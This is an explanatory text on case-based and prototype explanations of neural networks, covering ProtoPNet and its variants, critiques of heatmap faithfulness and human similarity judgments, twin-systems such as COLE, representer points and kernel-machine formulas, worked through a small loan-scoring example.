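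The number of prototypes an explanation must list can vary greatly with the network's design. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to networks that measure similarity by the angle between vectors, by probability distributions or by other formulas. On birds, a newly trained ProtoPNet needed 314 listed prototypes on average. ProtoPool, in which species can share prototypes, needed 67, the angle-based TesNet needed 58, and PIP-Net needed 18. On pet breeds, ProtoPNet needed 99 and PIP-Net needed 30. PIP-Net was only slightly less accurate than ProtoPNet, at 82.7% compared with 83.9% on birds and 88.7% compared with 89.3% on pets.

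PIP-Net has the shortest explanations on birds, largely because most weights in its last layer are zero and none is negative. A prototype whose weight for a species is zero cannot affect that species' total. Listing the prototypes with positive weights for the winning species therefore determines its total exactly, and the procedure only has to show that no other species' total can reach it. But a prototype in PIP-Net is one coordinate of the patch vectors, not a stored vector from a training picture. Training pictures can illustrate what the coordinate responds to, but the network doesn't compare the query with them, so it doesn't use cases in the literal sense.

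### The highlighted region

Even a complete list of prototypes would not show which parts of the photograph and the training picture each similarity score compares. To display a match, ProtoPNet stretches the 7 × 7 grid of scores over the photograph as a heatmap and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5% of pixels. It uses the same method to choose the part of the training picture shown as the prototype. This treats a patch vector in the top right of the grid as a description of the top right of the photograph.

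Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) object in *Keep the Faith* that in the encoders ProtoPNet uses, each patch vector depends on the whole photograph. They prove with a tiny network that a vector's position in the grid can correspond to entirely the wrong part of the picture. The network's input is a 3 × 3 picture that is blank except for the top left pixel. The first layer gives every position the value of its upper left neighbour, which moves the bright pixel to the centre. The second layer does the same but keeps only every other position, so its output is a 2 × 2 grid with the bright value in the bottom right. Stretching this grid into a heatmap would highlight the bottom right of the picture, although only the top left pixel had any effect.

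They also judge ProtoPNet's heatmaps by six axioms from earlier work on attribution, the practice of scoring each input feature's contribution to an output. They call an explanation faithful if it satisfies all six.

| Axiom | Requirement | Violation in ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | A feature that changes the output gets a non-zero score | The 5% cut-off removes pixels that matter |
| Dummy | A feature with no effect gets a score of zero | The map can highlight pixels with no effect |
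| Completeness | The scores add up to the difference in output between two inputs | The map covers all positions, but only one supplies the similarity |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs | The logarithm separates the distances in the map from the final score |
| Implementation invariance | Models with identical outputs get identical scores | None reported |
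| Symmetry | Features that can be swapped without effect get equal scores | None reported |

The dummy violation is a more serious objection than the logarithm, because it means that a reader may be looking at the wrong part of the picture. The logarithm matters to someone who reads the map as distances, but the last layer still adds up the similarity scores exactly as Chen and colleagues describe.

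Wolf and colleagues replace the heatmap with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who contributed to it. Suppose an output is 0 when two pixels are blanked out, 4 with only the first present, 0 with only the second, and 10 with both. The first pixel raises the output by 4 if it is added before the second and by 10 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 7. The second pixel adds 0 or 6, so its value is 3. The two values sum to the full output of 10. With thousands of pixels there are too many orders to try, so the new method, ProtoPFaith, approximates the values. It also drops the logarithm, so that the final score depends linearly on the squared distances.

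One test compared the two kinds of map by removing pixels from the training picture each prototype came from, in the order of importance each map gave. The distance to the prototype starts at zero and should grow quickly if the map is right about which pixels matter. The measure of this growth was 0.0004 for ProtoPNet's maps and 3.72 for ProtoPFaith's on birds, 0.0018 and 1.85 on dogs, and 0.0014 and 8.82 on chest X-rays. The factor of more than 1,000 exaggerates how much better ProtoPFaith's maps are, because they use Shapley values, which are themselves defined by removing pixels. But ProtoPNet's low scores are still a problem, because they mean that removing the pixels its maps rank highest barely affected the match.

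The new maps are also harder to interpret, as Wolf and colleagues concede. ProtoPNet highlighted small spots, whereas ProtoPFaith attributed most bird prototypes to the head and body together, along with large parts of the background. On the X-rays, almost all of ProtoPNet's prototypes seemed to lie in the background, while ProtoPFaith's maps included parts of the lungs and general anatomy such as the heart and spine. If the new maps are accurate, the crop of a bird's head in a ProtoPNet explanation stands for a vector that summarises much of the photograph.

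An explanation can satisfy all six axioms without being faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because implementation invariance requires the same explanation for models that reach the same outputs in different ways. Shapley values describe how a similarity score responds to pixels, but not how the encoder computes that score.

The rectangle can also introduce an error. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, give an example in which the heatmap highlights several spots in the background, but the rectangle around them includes the object between them, so a viewer would conclude that the network had responded to the object. Davoodi and colleagues instead outlined the areas where the activation was above 70%. Chen and colleagues had also noticed background prototypes, and reported that one can usually detect and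 remove them automatically because their nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes.

### Looking alike to the network and to people

A phrase such as "this looks like that" encourages readers to judge the similarity by eye. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the explanation works only if the network's measure of similarity matches people's, and they designed two experiments to test this.

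In the first, they took photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly and added noise too faint for people to see, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. They chose the noise to make a prototype match a different part of the picture. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched another bird's stomach after the noise was added, with a higher score than it had given the head, while the network still named the right species. They tried to shift the matches of the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photographs, and shifted at least one in 99.5% of photographs for one encoder and 93.0% for another.

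Training the networks on deliberately perturbed pictures, a standard defence known as adversarial training, reduced the attack's success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. But accuracy on normal photographs also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Few users would accept such a loss of accuracy for a better explanation. The attack is artificial, since someone has to design the noise for each picture. It shows that a high similarity score can occur without a visible resemblance, but not how often this happens in normal use.

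The second experiment is closer to what could happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, as if they had come from a different source. Compression leaves traces that people barely notice. The three networks correctly classified 80% to 82% of the test pictures when these were compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% of the original test pictures. The networks had evidently learned to use the traces. Their explanations still paired one bird's head with another's, without indicating that compression was part of the similarity.

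This problem was easier to fix. When the researchers compressed each training picture with a probability of one half, regardless of species, accuracy on the original pictures rose to between 76% and 78%, and the similarity scores became much more stable, though not completely. But this fix requires knowing about the compression. People can easily spot an absurd match between birds, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, but they may have no idea what a sensible match looks like in medical images, where a hospital's equipment could leave similar traces.

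*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation, including those from ProtoPNet and from ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, on nearly 1,000 people. For ProtoPNet, participants saw the matched pairs of prototype and image region and rated how similar they looked. These ratings often differed from the network's similarity scores. Across the study, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing. When they saw four possible answers with an explanation for each, they picked the correct one only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

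Most of these figures measure only plausibility, but the similarity ratings test whether people can see the resemblance between an input and a prototype, which the explanation leaves them to find for themselves. Someone who sees no resemblance may learn nothing from a high similarity score about why the network matched the two, even if the score is accurate.

Davoodi and colleagues criticise the study's design. The study covered only two prototype methods and one dataset, asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and used the potentially misleading rectangles. It also hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, so participants didn't see the process the network follows. For their own experiments, Davoodi and colleagues trained six prototype methods on birds, cars and animals, and had people choose the better of two prototypes instead of rating each one. Their criticisms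 weaken any precise estimate of the gap between human and machine similarity, but the gap remains, as their own examples include a prototype and a matched region with no apparent resemblance.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues, including ProtoPNet designers Chen and Rudin, tried to make the resemblance easier to identify in *This Looks Like Those* (2023). They changed the network so that several training patches illustrate each prototype instead of one. If all the patches are the same shade of blue but differ in shape, a reader can infer that the colour matters. They report accuracy comparable to the networks they modified. An earlier proposal, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), leaves ProtoPNet as it is and adds an explanation of each prototype after training. This is a reasonable aid to readers, but it gives up part of the original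 advantage because the network does not use the added explanation to classify images.

Showing several patches works best when the shared property is visible and the patches otherwise differ. In the compression experiment, every training patch from an affected species would have carried the same faint traces, and a reader who compared five of them would probably still have concluded that the network was matching plumage.

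## Finding similar training cases for an ordinary neural network

An ordinary neural network does not store cases or prototypes after training. To explain one of its decisions with cases, someone has to search the training data afterwards for cases similar to the query. The choice of similarity measure determines which cases readers see and what they can learn about the network from them.

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, call a neural network and a search for similar training cases a twin-system if the two run side by side on the same data and the search uses some description of what the network has learned. The network makes the predictions and the search explains them. They checked 1,102 papers and found 34 about such systems, the earliest from 1999.

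### Distance between inputs and between embeddings

The simplest measure of similarity is the distance between raw inputs, such as the differences between two applicants' scores and incomes. This distance doesn't depend on the network, so the search would return the same files even if a bank replaced its network.

*Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* (Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues, 1999) used a trained neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia to measure the distance between cases. As Keane and Kenny describe the method, it runs the query and every training case through the network and records the activations in the hidden layer, the numbers that make up the embedding. It then picks the cases whose activations have the smallest Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) from the query's. Two patients with different records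 can count as similar if the network represents them alike. The paper gave no detailed results and did not test the explanations on users.

Euclidean distance treats every activation as equally important, but a later layer may multiply one activation by a large weight and another by almost zero. Two inputs with similar embeddings can therefore still get very different scores.

### Weights from a local linear model

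Another approach keeps the original features, which a reader can understand, and weights them by how much they affect the network's predictions. A South Korean group did this around 2000 by setting each feature to zero in turn across the training data and averaging the change in the network's predictions. This method uses the same weights for every query, even though a feature can matter for one query and not another. For example, body weight affects a person's blood alcohol only if they have been drinking.

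Nugent and Cunningham therefore calculate new feature weights for each query. They make many copies of the query, alter one feature in each, and record what the network predicts for these artificial cases. Then they fit a linear model to the predictions, counting cases closer to the query more heavily. The size of each coefficient shows how sensitive the prediction is to that feature near the query, and becomes the feature's weight in a nearest-neighbour search of the real cases.

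In one example, a man weighing 79 kg had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes, and the network predicted a blood alcohol level of 26. The search returned the case of a 70 kg man who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21. According to the accompanying text, the amount and duration were the most important features, and the smaller amount and longer duration both lowered the second man's level. For a query with no alcohol consumed, only the amount mattered in the local model.

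These weights change the relative importance of features, but they don't account for where the decision boundary lies. In the loan example, there is only one feature and the line has a slope of 0.3 everywhere, so weighting multiplies every distance by the same number. The search would still return the loan granted at 5 as the explanation for the refusal at 4.5.

### Comparing contributions

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, compare how much each feature contributed to the network's output. Suppose the last layer of a network computes the score of a class from n activations:

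score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Here xᵢ is an activation, wᵢ is the weight that connects it to the class, and b is a constant. The contribution of activation i is

cᵢ = wᵢxᵢ.

The contributions and the constant add up to the score. Kenny and Keane's method, COLE (Contributions Oriented Local Explanations), retrieves the training cases whose lists of contributions are closest to the query's.

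A small example shows how this can change the result. A query has activations (2, 1), the class weights are (0.1, 3) and the constant is zero. The training data contain two cases, P and Q.

| Input | Activations | Contributions | Class score | Distance by activations | Distance by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 1) | (0.2, 3) | 3.2 | – | – |
| Case P | (2, 0) | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
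| Case Q | (5, 1) | (0.5, 3) | 3.5 | 3 | 0.3 |

P is closer to the query in its activations, but it lacks the one activation that produced nearly all of the query's score. Q is much closer than P in its contributions because the first activation, where Q differs a lot from the query, barely affects the score.

Two inputs with similar contributions must have similar scores for the class, because their scores cannot differ by more than the sum of the differences between their contributions. But inputs with similar scores can have very different contributions. A case with activations (32, 0) would also score 3.2, but its whole score would come from the first activation. Its distance from the query by contributions would be 4.2, so COLE would rank it behind both P and Q. The method therefore looks for cases that get a similar score for similar reasons, as far as the activations can express those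 reasons.

However, a similar score for one class doesn't guarantee the same decision. Suppose a rival class has weights (1, 0). It scores 2 for the query and 5 for Q, so the network would put the query in the original class and Q in the rival one. For networks with one output per class, COLE deals with this by computing each input's contributions to its predicted class. Q's contributions would then be (5, 0), at a distance of 5.7 from the query's.

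In networks with several layers after the chosen features, no single weight connects a feature to a class, so Kenny and Keane estimate the contributions with methods that pass shares of the output back through the layers. The most successful was DeepLIFT, which measures activations relative to a reference value, in their case zero. Calculating the contributions for CIFAR-10's 60,000 pictures took just under two hours on a laptop. After that, computing a query's own contributions took up to 30 seconds, and finding its similar cases took less than a twentieth of a second.

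### How often the twin agrees with the network

To compare the measures, Kenny and Keane took a vote among the retrieved cases and counted how often the result matched the network's prediction. The table gives the percentage of matches for small networks trained on tabular data. The first three datasets have more than two possible outcomes, and the others have two.

| Dataset | Unweighted features | Local linear weights | Contributions (DeepLIFT) |
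|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 | 81.2 | 83.4 | 100.0 |
| Thyroid disease | 98.8 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Nursery | 79.0 | 87.8 | 100.0 |
| Adult census | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Credit default | 97.1 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| Bank marketing | 93.6 | 93.4 | 96.7 |
| Breast cancer | 89.5 | 93.0 | 98.3 |
| Mean | 91.1 | 93.3 | 99.0 |

The local linear weights did slightly worse on average than methods that use one set of weights for all queries, which reached 94.4% to 95.4%. In five image tests, mean agreement was 84.9% with plain activations and 99.6% with contributions. The gap was widest on CIFAR-10 with features from a large pretrained network, where agreement rose from 70.5% to 98.4%.

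Kenny and Keane made the test easier by first removing the training cases that the network misclassified. Leaving them in lowered agreement but didn't appreciably change the ranking of the methods. A bank using such a system would have to decide how to handle these cases. If the network classifies an old application as a grant but the bank refused it, the search could return that refusal as the explanation for a new grant. Showing the network's prediction beside the recorded outcome would at least make the conflict visible.

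A more basic problem is that COLE uses the network's answer to choose the cases, which can produce agreement by itself. With a single output, an applicant's score contributes 0.3x to the loan line. For the applicant at 4.5, who is refused under the line, the nearest contribution belongs to the loan granted at 5, so the twin's outcome differs from the line's. But we can write the same line as two outputs, 0.15x - 0.7 for granting and 0.7 - 0.15x for refusing, and let the larger one decide, without changing any decision. The contributions are now 0.15x for accepted applicants and -0.15x for refused ones, which gives -0.675 for the query, -0.45 for the case at 3 and 0.75 for the case at 5. The search now returns the case at 3, a refusal, so the twin's outcome matches the line's.

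This may partly explain why agreement was perfect on the three tables with more than two outcomes, where the networks had one output per outcome. Kenny and Keane suggest instead that the additional weights in such networks help separate the classes. Either way, high agreement is useful because it prevents explanations that contradict the decision, but it is weak evidence that the twin reproduces the network's reasoning.

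### What the retrieved cases can support

If the contributions are accurate, a bank can truthfully tell an applicant that the network gives her application and an earlier one similar scores for similar reasons, but not that the network used the earlier one to score hers. Deleting the earlier application from the archive would change the explanation but not the network's output.

The developers of twin-systems have described their results with varying caution. In 2019, Kenny and Keane described their approach as much closer to justifying an answer than to revealing how the system reached it. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) treats the agreement results as credible evidence that the twin "has abstracted the ANN's [artificial neural network's] decision-making process". The cautious description is easier to defend because the network, unlike the twin, doesn't reach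 its answer by comparing cases.

The difference between similarity and influence matters when a network makes a mistake. One network classified a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the three nearest training cases were zeros that looked like sixes. In *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, Keane and Kenny (2019) conclude that the mistake was reasonable because the network had been trained on examples like these. This is plausible, but it is a claim about influence, and the search shows only that the trained network treats these zeros and the 6 alike.

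### Dodge's objections

Dodge's main objection is that explanations citing similar training cases are sound only for nearest-neighbour models and the like. This doesn't apply if the explanations are meant to show only that the network treats the cases and the query alike. But he also objects to the reliance on similarity itself.

A small difference between a case and the query can change the decision near the decision boundary, but not far from it. In the loan example, case 5 is about equally far from applicants at 5.4 and 4.5, but only the applicant at 5.4 is on the same side of the line's boundary as case 5. Comparing contributions helps because it limits how much the scores of the case and the query can differ. If the query's score is further from the boundary than this limit, the case must be on the same side. To check this, a reader needs the explanation to give the score and the boundary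 as well as the case.

Dodge adds that distances become less meaningful when the data omit relevant features. An insurer may record customers' mileage but not their willingness to take risks, and adding the missing feature could change which customers are nearest. This is a serious problem for using a case to justify an insurance rating, but much less of one for explaining the network, which didn't have the missing feature either.

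In his view, cases that don't contradict the decision outright can still be weak evidence. An explanation may amount to "I labelled this an A, 50% of nearby things are As". Even a case that agrees with the decision doesn't prove anything about the model in general, since generalizing from a single example is a fallacy. Twin-systems reduce the number of contradictions, but using the network's answer to help choose cases can easily do that without making the cases stronger evidence that the answer is right. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is fit for use would still need its error rates and other tests.

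Like voting models, twin-systems need old cases that the organisation is allowed to show. Dodge warns that removing names may not be enough, because a combination of details such as birth date, gender and location can identify someone.

Dodge prefers explanations that refer to the decision boundary, such as a list of single-feature changes that would reverse the decision. For the applicant at 5.4, the explanation would be that applicants scoring below about 4.67 are refused. This describes the line directly, without using anyone else's file. It also shows the applicant how far above the cutoff she was, which the nearest case doesn't. When there are many features, the list covers only changes to one feature at a time, so a similar case may still help a reader who wants to see a whole application that the network treats the same way.

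### How people respond to similar cases

Dodge also argues that users dislike case-based explanations, but the evidence is mixed. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) cites a 2020 study by Jeyakumar and colleagues as showing that users heavily prefer explanation by example. In their survey, Keane and Kenny found fewer than five papers that had adequately tested with users whether cases made a model easier to interpret.

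Later experiments with twin-systems tested how similar cases affect people's judgment of a network's answers. In two experiments with 349 people, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found that similar cases made a classifier's mistakes seem more correct. Participants trusted the classifier less and considered it less reasonable when its error rate rose above 4%. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies with a network that reads handwritten digits, in which only some participants saw similar cases and the error rate varied from 3% to 60%. The cases affected only how people perceived the errors. According to Keane and colleagues, people judged wrong answers more favourably, but the cases did not improve their low opinion of a network that made mistakes.

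Someone who sees a 6 labelled as 0, shown next to zeros that look like sixes, may well find the mistake more understandable. That can help a developer looking for the cause, but it is a disadvantage for someone deciding whether to accept the answer if it makes a wrong answer seem more correct.

Kenny, Delaney and Keane tried to make the similarity more specific by highlighting parts of the pictures. Their method finds the region of the query that contributes most to the network's answer, searches the 50 nearest training pictures for the region with the most similar internal representation, and draws a box around each. To avoid irrelevant matches, it considers only regions of the training pictures that are important to the network. The search establishes only that the two regions have similar representations, although Kenny and colleagues describe the matched region as the place where the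 network learned the feature. The boxes may also mislead because a vector at one position in the grid can depend on the whole picture, as Wolf and colleagues pointed out for ProtoPNet.

As a partial check, they covered important regions in all the training pictures and then trained the network further. With one version of the method, test accuracy on birds fell to 45.9%, compared with 61.6% when they covered random regions. On ImageNet, the figures were 65.7% and 68.4%. The important regions evidently contain information that the networks use, particularly for birds, but this doesn't show that a network learned a query's feature from the one picture in the explanation.

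They then asked 163 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the network had labelled pictures correctly. Each participant saw 24 misclassified pictures, 12 with boxes and 12 without, and 8 correctly classified ones as attention checks. Every picture came with a similar training case. The participants were split into two groups, and one group saw boxes on the misclassified pictures that the other group saw without them.

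Boxes did not consistently raise the ratings. The researchers separated out seven ambiguous pictures that participants had rated as relatively correct. One showed a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the network had labelled "lemon". For the four ambiguous pictures in one of the sets, the average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. The reported p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Because the researchers also chose the grouping after seeing the results, the finding is better treated as a hypothesis for another study than as evidence that boxes improve people's judgment.

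Even a large, reliable effect on people's reactions would not show that the explanations were faithful. Participants who saw the same label beside the same case should have given the same ratings even if a different network had produced that label for different reasons.

The reactions may not even carry over to other users. Ford and Keane (2022) point out that few studies consider how much people know about the subject of an explanation, although trainee doctors and experienced consultants may understand the same explanation differently. Almost anyone can judge whether a picture shows a lemon, but a trainee may be convinced by an explanation that pairs two similar-looking scans, when a consultant would immediately tell them apart.

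## Writing a network's output as a sum over its training cases

A twin-system searches for cases outside the network, but researchers can also write the network's output as a sum with one term for each training case. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, concludes from one such formula that deep networks are close to kernel machines, which store training cases and compare each query with them. If he is right, neural networks are exemplar-based models, and a bank could truthfully tell an applicant that its network had compared her with earlier borrowers.

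### The loan line as a weighted vote

The line that the bank fitted to its six cases is simple enough to show what such a sum looks like. For an applicant with score x, give the case with score xᵢ the weight

hᵢ(x) = 1/6 + (x - 4.67)(xᵢ - 4.67) / 53.33.

Here 6 is the number of cases, 4.67 is their average score and 53.33 is the sum of the scores' squared deviations from that average. Multiplying each case's weight by its outcome (-1 or +1) and adding the products gives 0.3x - 1.4, the same line as before.

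| Case | Outcome | Weight for an applicant at 5.4 | Weight for an applicant at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refused | 0.116 | -0.2 |
| 2 | refused | 0.130 | -0.1 |
| 3 | refused | 0.144 | 0 |
| 5 | granted | 0.171 | 0.2 |
| 8 | granted | 0.213 | 0.5 |
| 9 | granted | 0.226 | 0.6 |

At 5.4, the granted cases have a total weight of 0.61 and the refused ones 0.39. The difference, 0.22, is the line's output. This has the form of a vote among all six cases, but the granted case farthest from the applicant, at 9, has the most weight. The nearest case, at 5, ranks third, with 17% of the weight compared with 65% in the distance-weighted vote, because cases far from the average score affect a line's slope the most.

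For an applicant who scores 10, the refused cases count towards granting the loan. Cases 1 and 2 have negative weights and negative outcomes, so together they contribute 0.3 to the output of 1.6. This makes sense as an account of the fitting, because refusals at very low scores make the line steeper, and a steeper line is higher at 10. It makes much less sense as a vote, since the bank would have to tell the applicant that it was lending to her partly because it had refused someone with a score of 1. Negative weights are not limited to unusual applicants, since case 1 has one for every applicant who scores above about 7.1.

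### Representer points

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) derived a sum over training cases for the last layer of a neural network. The theorem holds under two conditions. First, the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, must include a penalty on large weights in the last layer, equal to λ times the sum of their squares. Second, training must reach a stationary point, where the penalised loss has a slope of zero with respect to every weight.

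At such a point, the pull of the training cases on the last-layer weights exactly balances the penalty's pull towards zero. It follows that the weights for a class are themselves a weighted sum of the embeddings f₁, …, fₙ of the n training cases. Multiplying them by the query's embedding f gives the network's score for the class:

score = α₁(f₁ · f) + α₂(f₂ · f) + … + αₙ(fₙ · f).

The dot product fᵢ · f, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, measures similarity. The coefficient αᵢ is -1/(2λn) times the rate at which the loss on case i changes with that case's score. It is usually large for cases the network gets wrong or barely gets right, and close to zero for cases it fits well.

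Yeh and colleagues call each term a representer value. Cases with positive values (excitatory) raise the score, and cases with negative values (inhibitory) lower it. In one of their examples, a network mistook an antelope for a deer. The most inhibitory training pictures showed antelopes together with other animals, but were labeled as the other animals. Those labels plausibly explain the mistake, and a search only for pictures that support the network's answer would probably have missed them.

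Many existing networks were trained without this penalty. For these, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with the penalty, training it to imitate the original network's outputs instead of the recorded labels, because a network retrained on the labels might behave differently. On CIFAR-10, this took less than a minute, and the probabilities computed from the sum had a correlation of almost 1 with the original network's. They also tested whether the coefficients could help find labeling errors. They flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse pictures, then checked the cases with the largest coefficients first. This uncovered about as many wrong labels as using influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a case.

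Like a wrapper box, the sum leaves the embedding unexplained. The 2021 survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* lists this as the method's main drawback. It also suggests that representer points could count as a property of a specially built model, since they depend on how the last layer was trained.

### Two exact sums for one line

The loan example shows a further difficulty. If the bank fits its line using Yeh and colleagues' penalty on both the slope and the intercept, with λ = 1/6, it gets a flatter line, 0.219x - 0.877, which crosses zero at a score of 4. The output for the applicant who scored 5.4 is 0.307.

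There are now two ways to divide this output among the six cases: a weighted vote like the one above, adjusted for the penalty, and representer values. For representer values, with squared error and this λ, a case's coefficient is its outcome minus the line's output for it. The embedding of a score x is the pair (1, x), so the dot product of case i with the query is 1 + 5.4xᵢ.

| Case | Outcome | Line's output for the case | Contribution in the weighted vote | Representer value |
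|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1 | -0.658 | -0.085 | -2.19 |
| 2 | -1 | -0.438 | -0.105 | -6.63 |
| 3 | -1 | -0.219 | -0.124 | -13.43 |
| 5 | +1 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 21.86 |
| 8 | +1 | 0.877 | 0.220 | 5.45 |
| 9 | +1 | 1.096 | 0.239 | -4.76 |

Both columns use the same model, archive and applicant, and both add up to 0.307, apart from rounding. In the vote, the loan granted at 9 is the strongest support for the new one. Among the representer values, it counts against the new loan, because the line's output at 9 is already above 1 and the case pulls it down. Case 5 has by far the highest representer value.

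Both columns are correct. The vote shows how the output would change if someone changed a recorded outcome and refitted the line, while the representer values show how the remaining errors balance the penalty to keep the line where it is. But the two columns give a bank different answers about which case was behind its decision, and the exactness of a sum is no reason to prefer one.

### Following the network through its training

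Domingos's formula covers all the layers of a network. It does so by adding up what happened to the query's output during training.

The gradient for an input is a list of how quickly the output changes with each of the network's weights. The tangent kernel between two inputs is the dot product of their gradients. If it is large and positive, a training step that raises the output for one input also raises it for the other. In gradient descent, the standard method of training, each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Every training case contributes to that step, and its contribution changes the query's output in proportion to the tangent kernel between the case and the query. The trained network's output for the query is the untrained network's output plus these changes.

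Domingos groups the changes by case and writes the output as

a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ) + b.

The path kernel K(x, xᵢ) is the tangent kernel between the query and case i, summed over training. The coefficient aᵢ is the average strength of case i's push during training, weighted by the tangent kernel, and b is the untrained network's output for the query. The formula requires a differentiable model and loss, and it is exact only in the limit of infinitely small training steps. Domingos considers it a good approximation in practice because real steps are small, but leaves open how well it holds for larger steps.

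He concludes that a network's weights are "effectively a superposition of the training examples", and that the path kernel is the right measure for comparing a query with them. It is an unusual measure of similarity, because a query can score higher with a different case than with an identical one. For the loan line, the gradient at a score x is (1, x), so the tangent kernel between the applicant at 5.4 and case 5 is 1 + 5.4 × 5 = 28. It is 49.6 with case 9, but only 30.2 with a second applicant at exactly 5.4.

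### Coefficients that depend on the query

An ordinary kernel machine's coefficients and constant are fixed before any query arrives, and the query affects the output only through its similarity to the cases. In Domingos's formula, both aᵢ and b depend on the query. He acknowledges this in a remark, but argues that the coefficients still play a similar role, because they are higher for cases to which the loss was more sensitive during training.

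An invented example shows how much the dependence can matter. Suppose training has two steps, and one case pushes with a strength of 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Its tangent kernel with applicant A is 3 in the first step and 1 in the second, and with applicant B it is 1 and then 3. The path kernel is 4 for both applicants, so they are equally similar to the case. But the case's coefficient is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.1) / 4 = 0.775 for A and (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.1) / 4 = 0.325 for B, so the case counts more than twice as much for A.

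For a third applicant, the tangent kernel might be 1 and then -1. The case would have added 1 - 0.1 = 0.9 to her output, but the path kernel is 0, so computing the coefficient would mean dividing by zero. The sum of the pushes is still correct for her, but it can't be split into a similarity and an importance. This problem can arise in a deep network because its gradients change as it learns. It never arises for the loan line, whose gradients stay the same throughout training, so each case has the same coefficient for every query.

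In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) object to the dependence on the query and derive a formula without it. They follow the actual training steps. In each step, they hold each training case's gradient at its starting value and average the query's gradient along the straight line between the old and new weights. This gives an exact sum of kernel machines, one per training step.

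Merging these into a single kernel machine requires two more conditions. First, the untrained network must return the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues arrange by setting the last layer's weights to zero. Second, the coefficient for the strength of each case's push must stay constant during training. To achieve this, they treat the logarithm of a class's probability as the network's output. The usual loss is minus that logarithm for the correct class, so it always changes at the same rate with respect to the output. However, the logarithm's gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, so the strength of the push still varies, but through the kernel instead of the coefficient.

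The formula works mathematically. For a small network with three classes, it reproduced the outputs for 100 test points to within the computer's rounding error. On handwritten digits, a close match required 200 intermediate points for every training step. Using only one, as Bell and colleagues say earlier versions of the path kernel did, made the match worse.

As a measure of similarity, the exact kernel is no easier to interpret than Domingos's. Its values did not follow the ordinary distance between inputs, and in most directions they grew as a query moved away from the training data. It can also treat a new input differently from an identical training case, because it averages one gradient and holds the other fixed. The kernel is also not unique. Bell and colleagues point out that a path changing one weight at a time could connect the weights before and after a step, and the resulting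 kernel machine would have the same outputs.

Practitioners rarely train networks by plain gradient descent. They usually compute each step from a random batch of cases, and often use a method such as momentum, which adds part of the earlier steps to each new one, or Adam, which also rescales each weight's changes. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends Domingos's formula to these methods, with an error roughly proportional to the step size. It describes training as storing a memory of the cases, from which the network later retrieves information about a query.

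Two limits of their theorem matter for explanations. It describes the expected output, averaged over the random choice of batches, whereas a bank's applicant gets her decision from one particular network. It also assumes that the network is smooth, but networks that use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are only smooth in pieces. Guo and colleagues leave extending the theorem to such networks for later work.

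### From a sum over cases to a decision by cases

Domingos has a good answer to the objection that a network has no stored cases to compare with a new one. A kernel machine whose kernel is a dot product doesn't need to store its cases either. It can multiply each case by its coefficient and add the results into one list of weights in advance, and its outputs will be the same. Domingos thinks a network's weights store and match all the training cases at once in this way, using an amount of computation that no longer depends on how many there are. If a machine that keeps its cases always gives the same outputs as one that keeps only their weighted sum, it can seem pedantic to call only the first one exemplar-based.

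A case-based explanation names particular cases, but the fitted model no longer contains them. If the bank's archive held two identical copies of every file, the least-squares line would be the same, but each copy would have half the original file's weight in the sum. A clerk who typed 0.3 and -1.4 into the software without seeing any files would also install the same model. Either way, the computer multiplies the applicant's score by 0.3 and subtracts 1.4. The sum over cases doesn't describe this procedure, because the sum can change, or have no cases to refer to, while the procedure stays the same.

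This is even clearer for path kernels, because the sum depends on the path the weights took during training. Bell and colleagues had to save the network's state at every training step to compute their kernel for the digit classifier, whereas a network in use has only its final weights.

Domingos's theorem applies to every model trained by gradient descent, including a straight line with only a slope and an intercept. If that were enough to make a neural network exemplar-based, the line would be exemplar-based too, and the term would no longer distinguish models that look up cases from models that don't.

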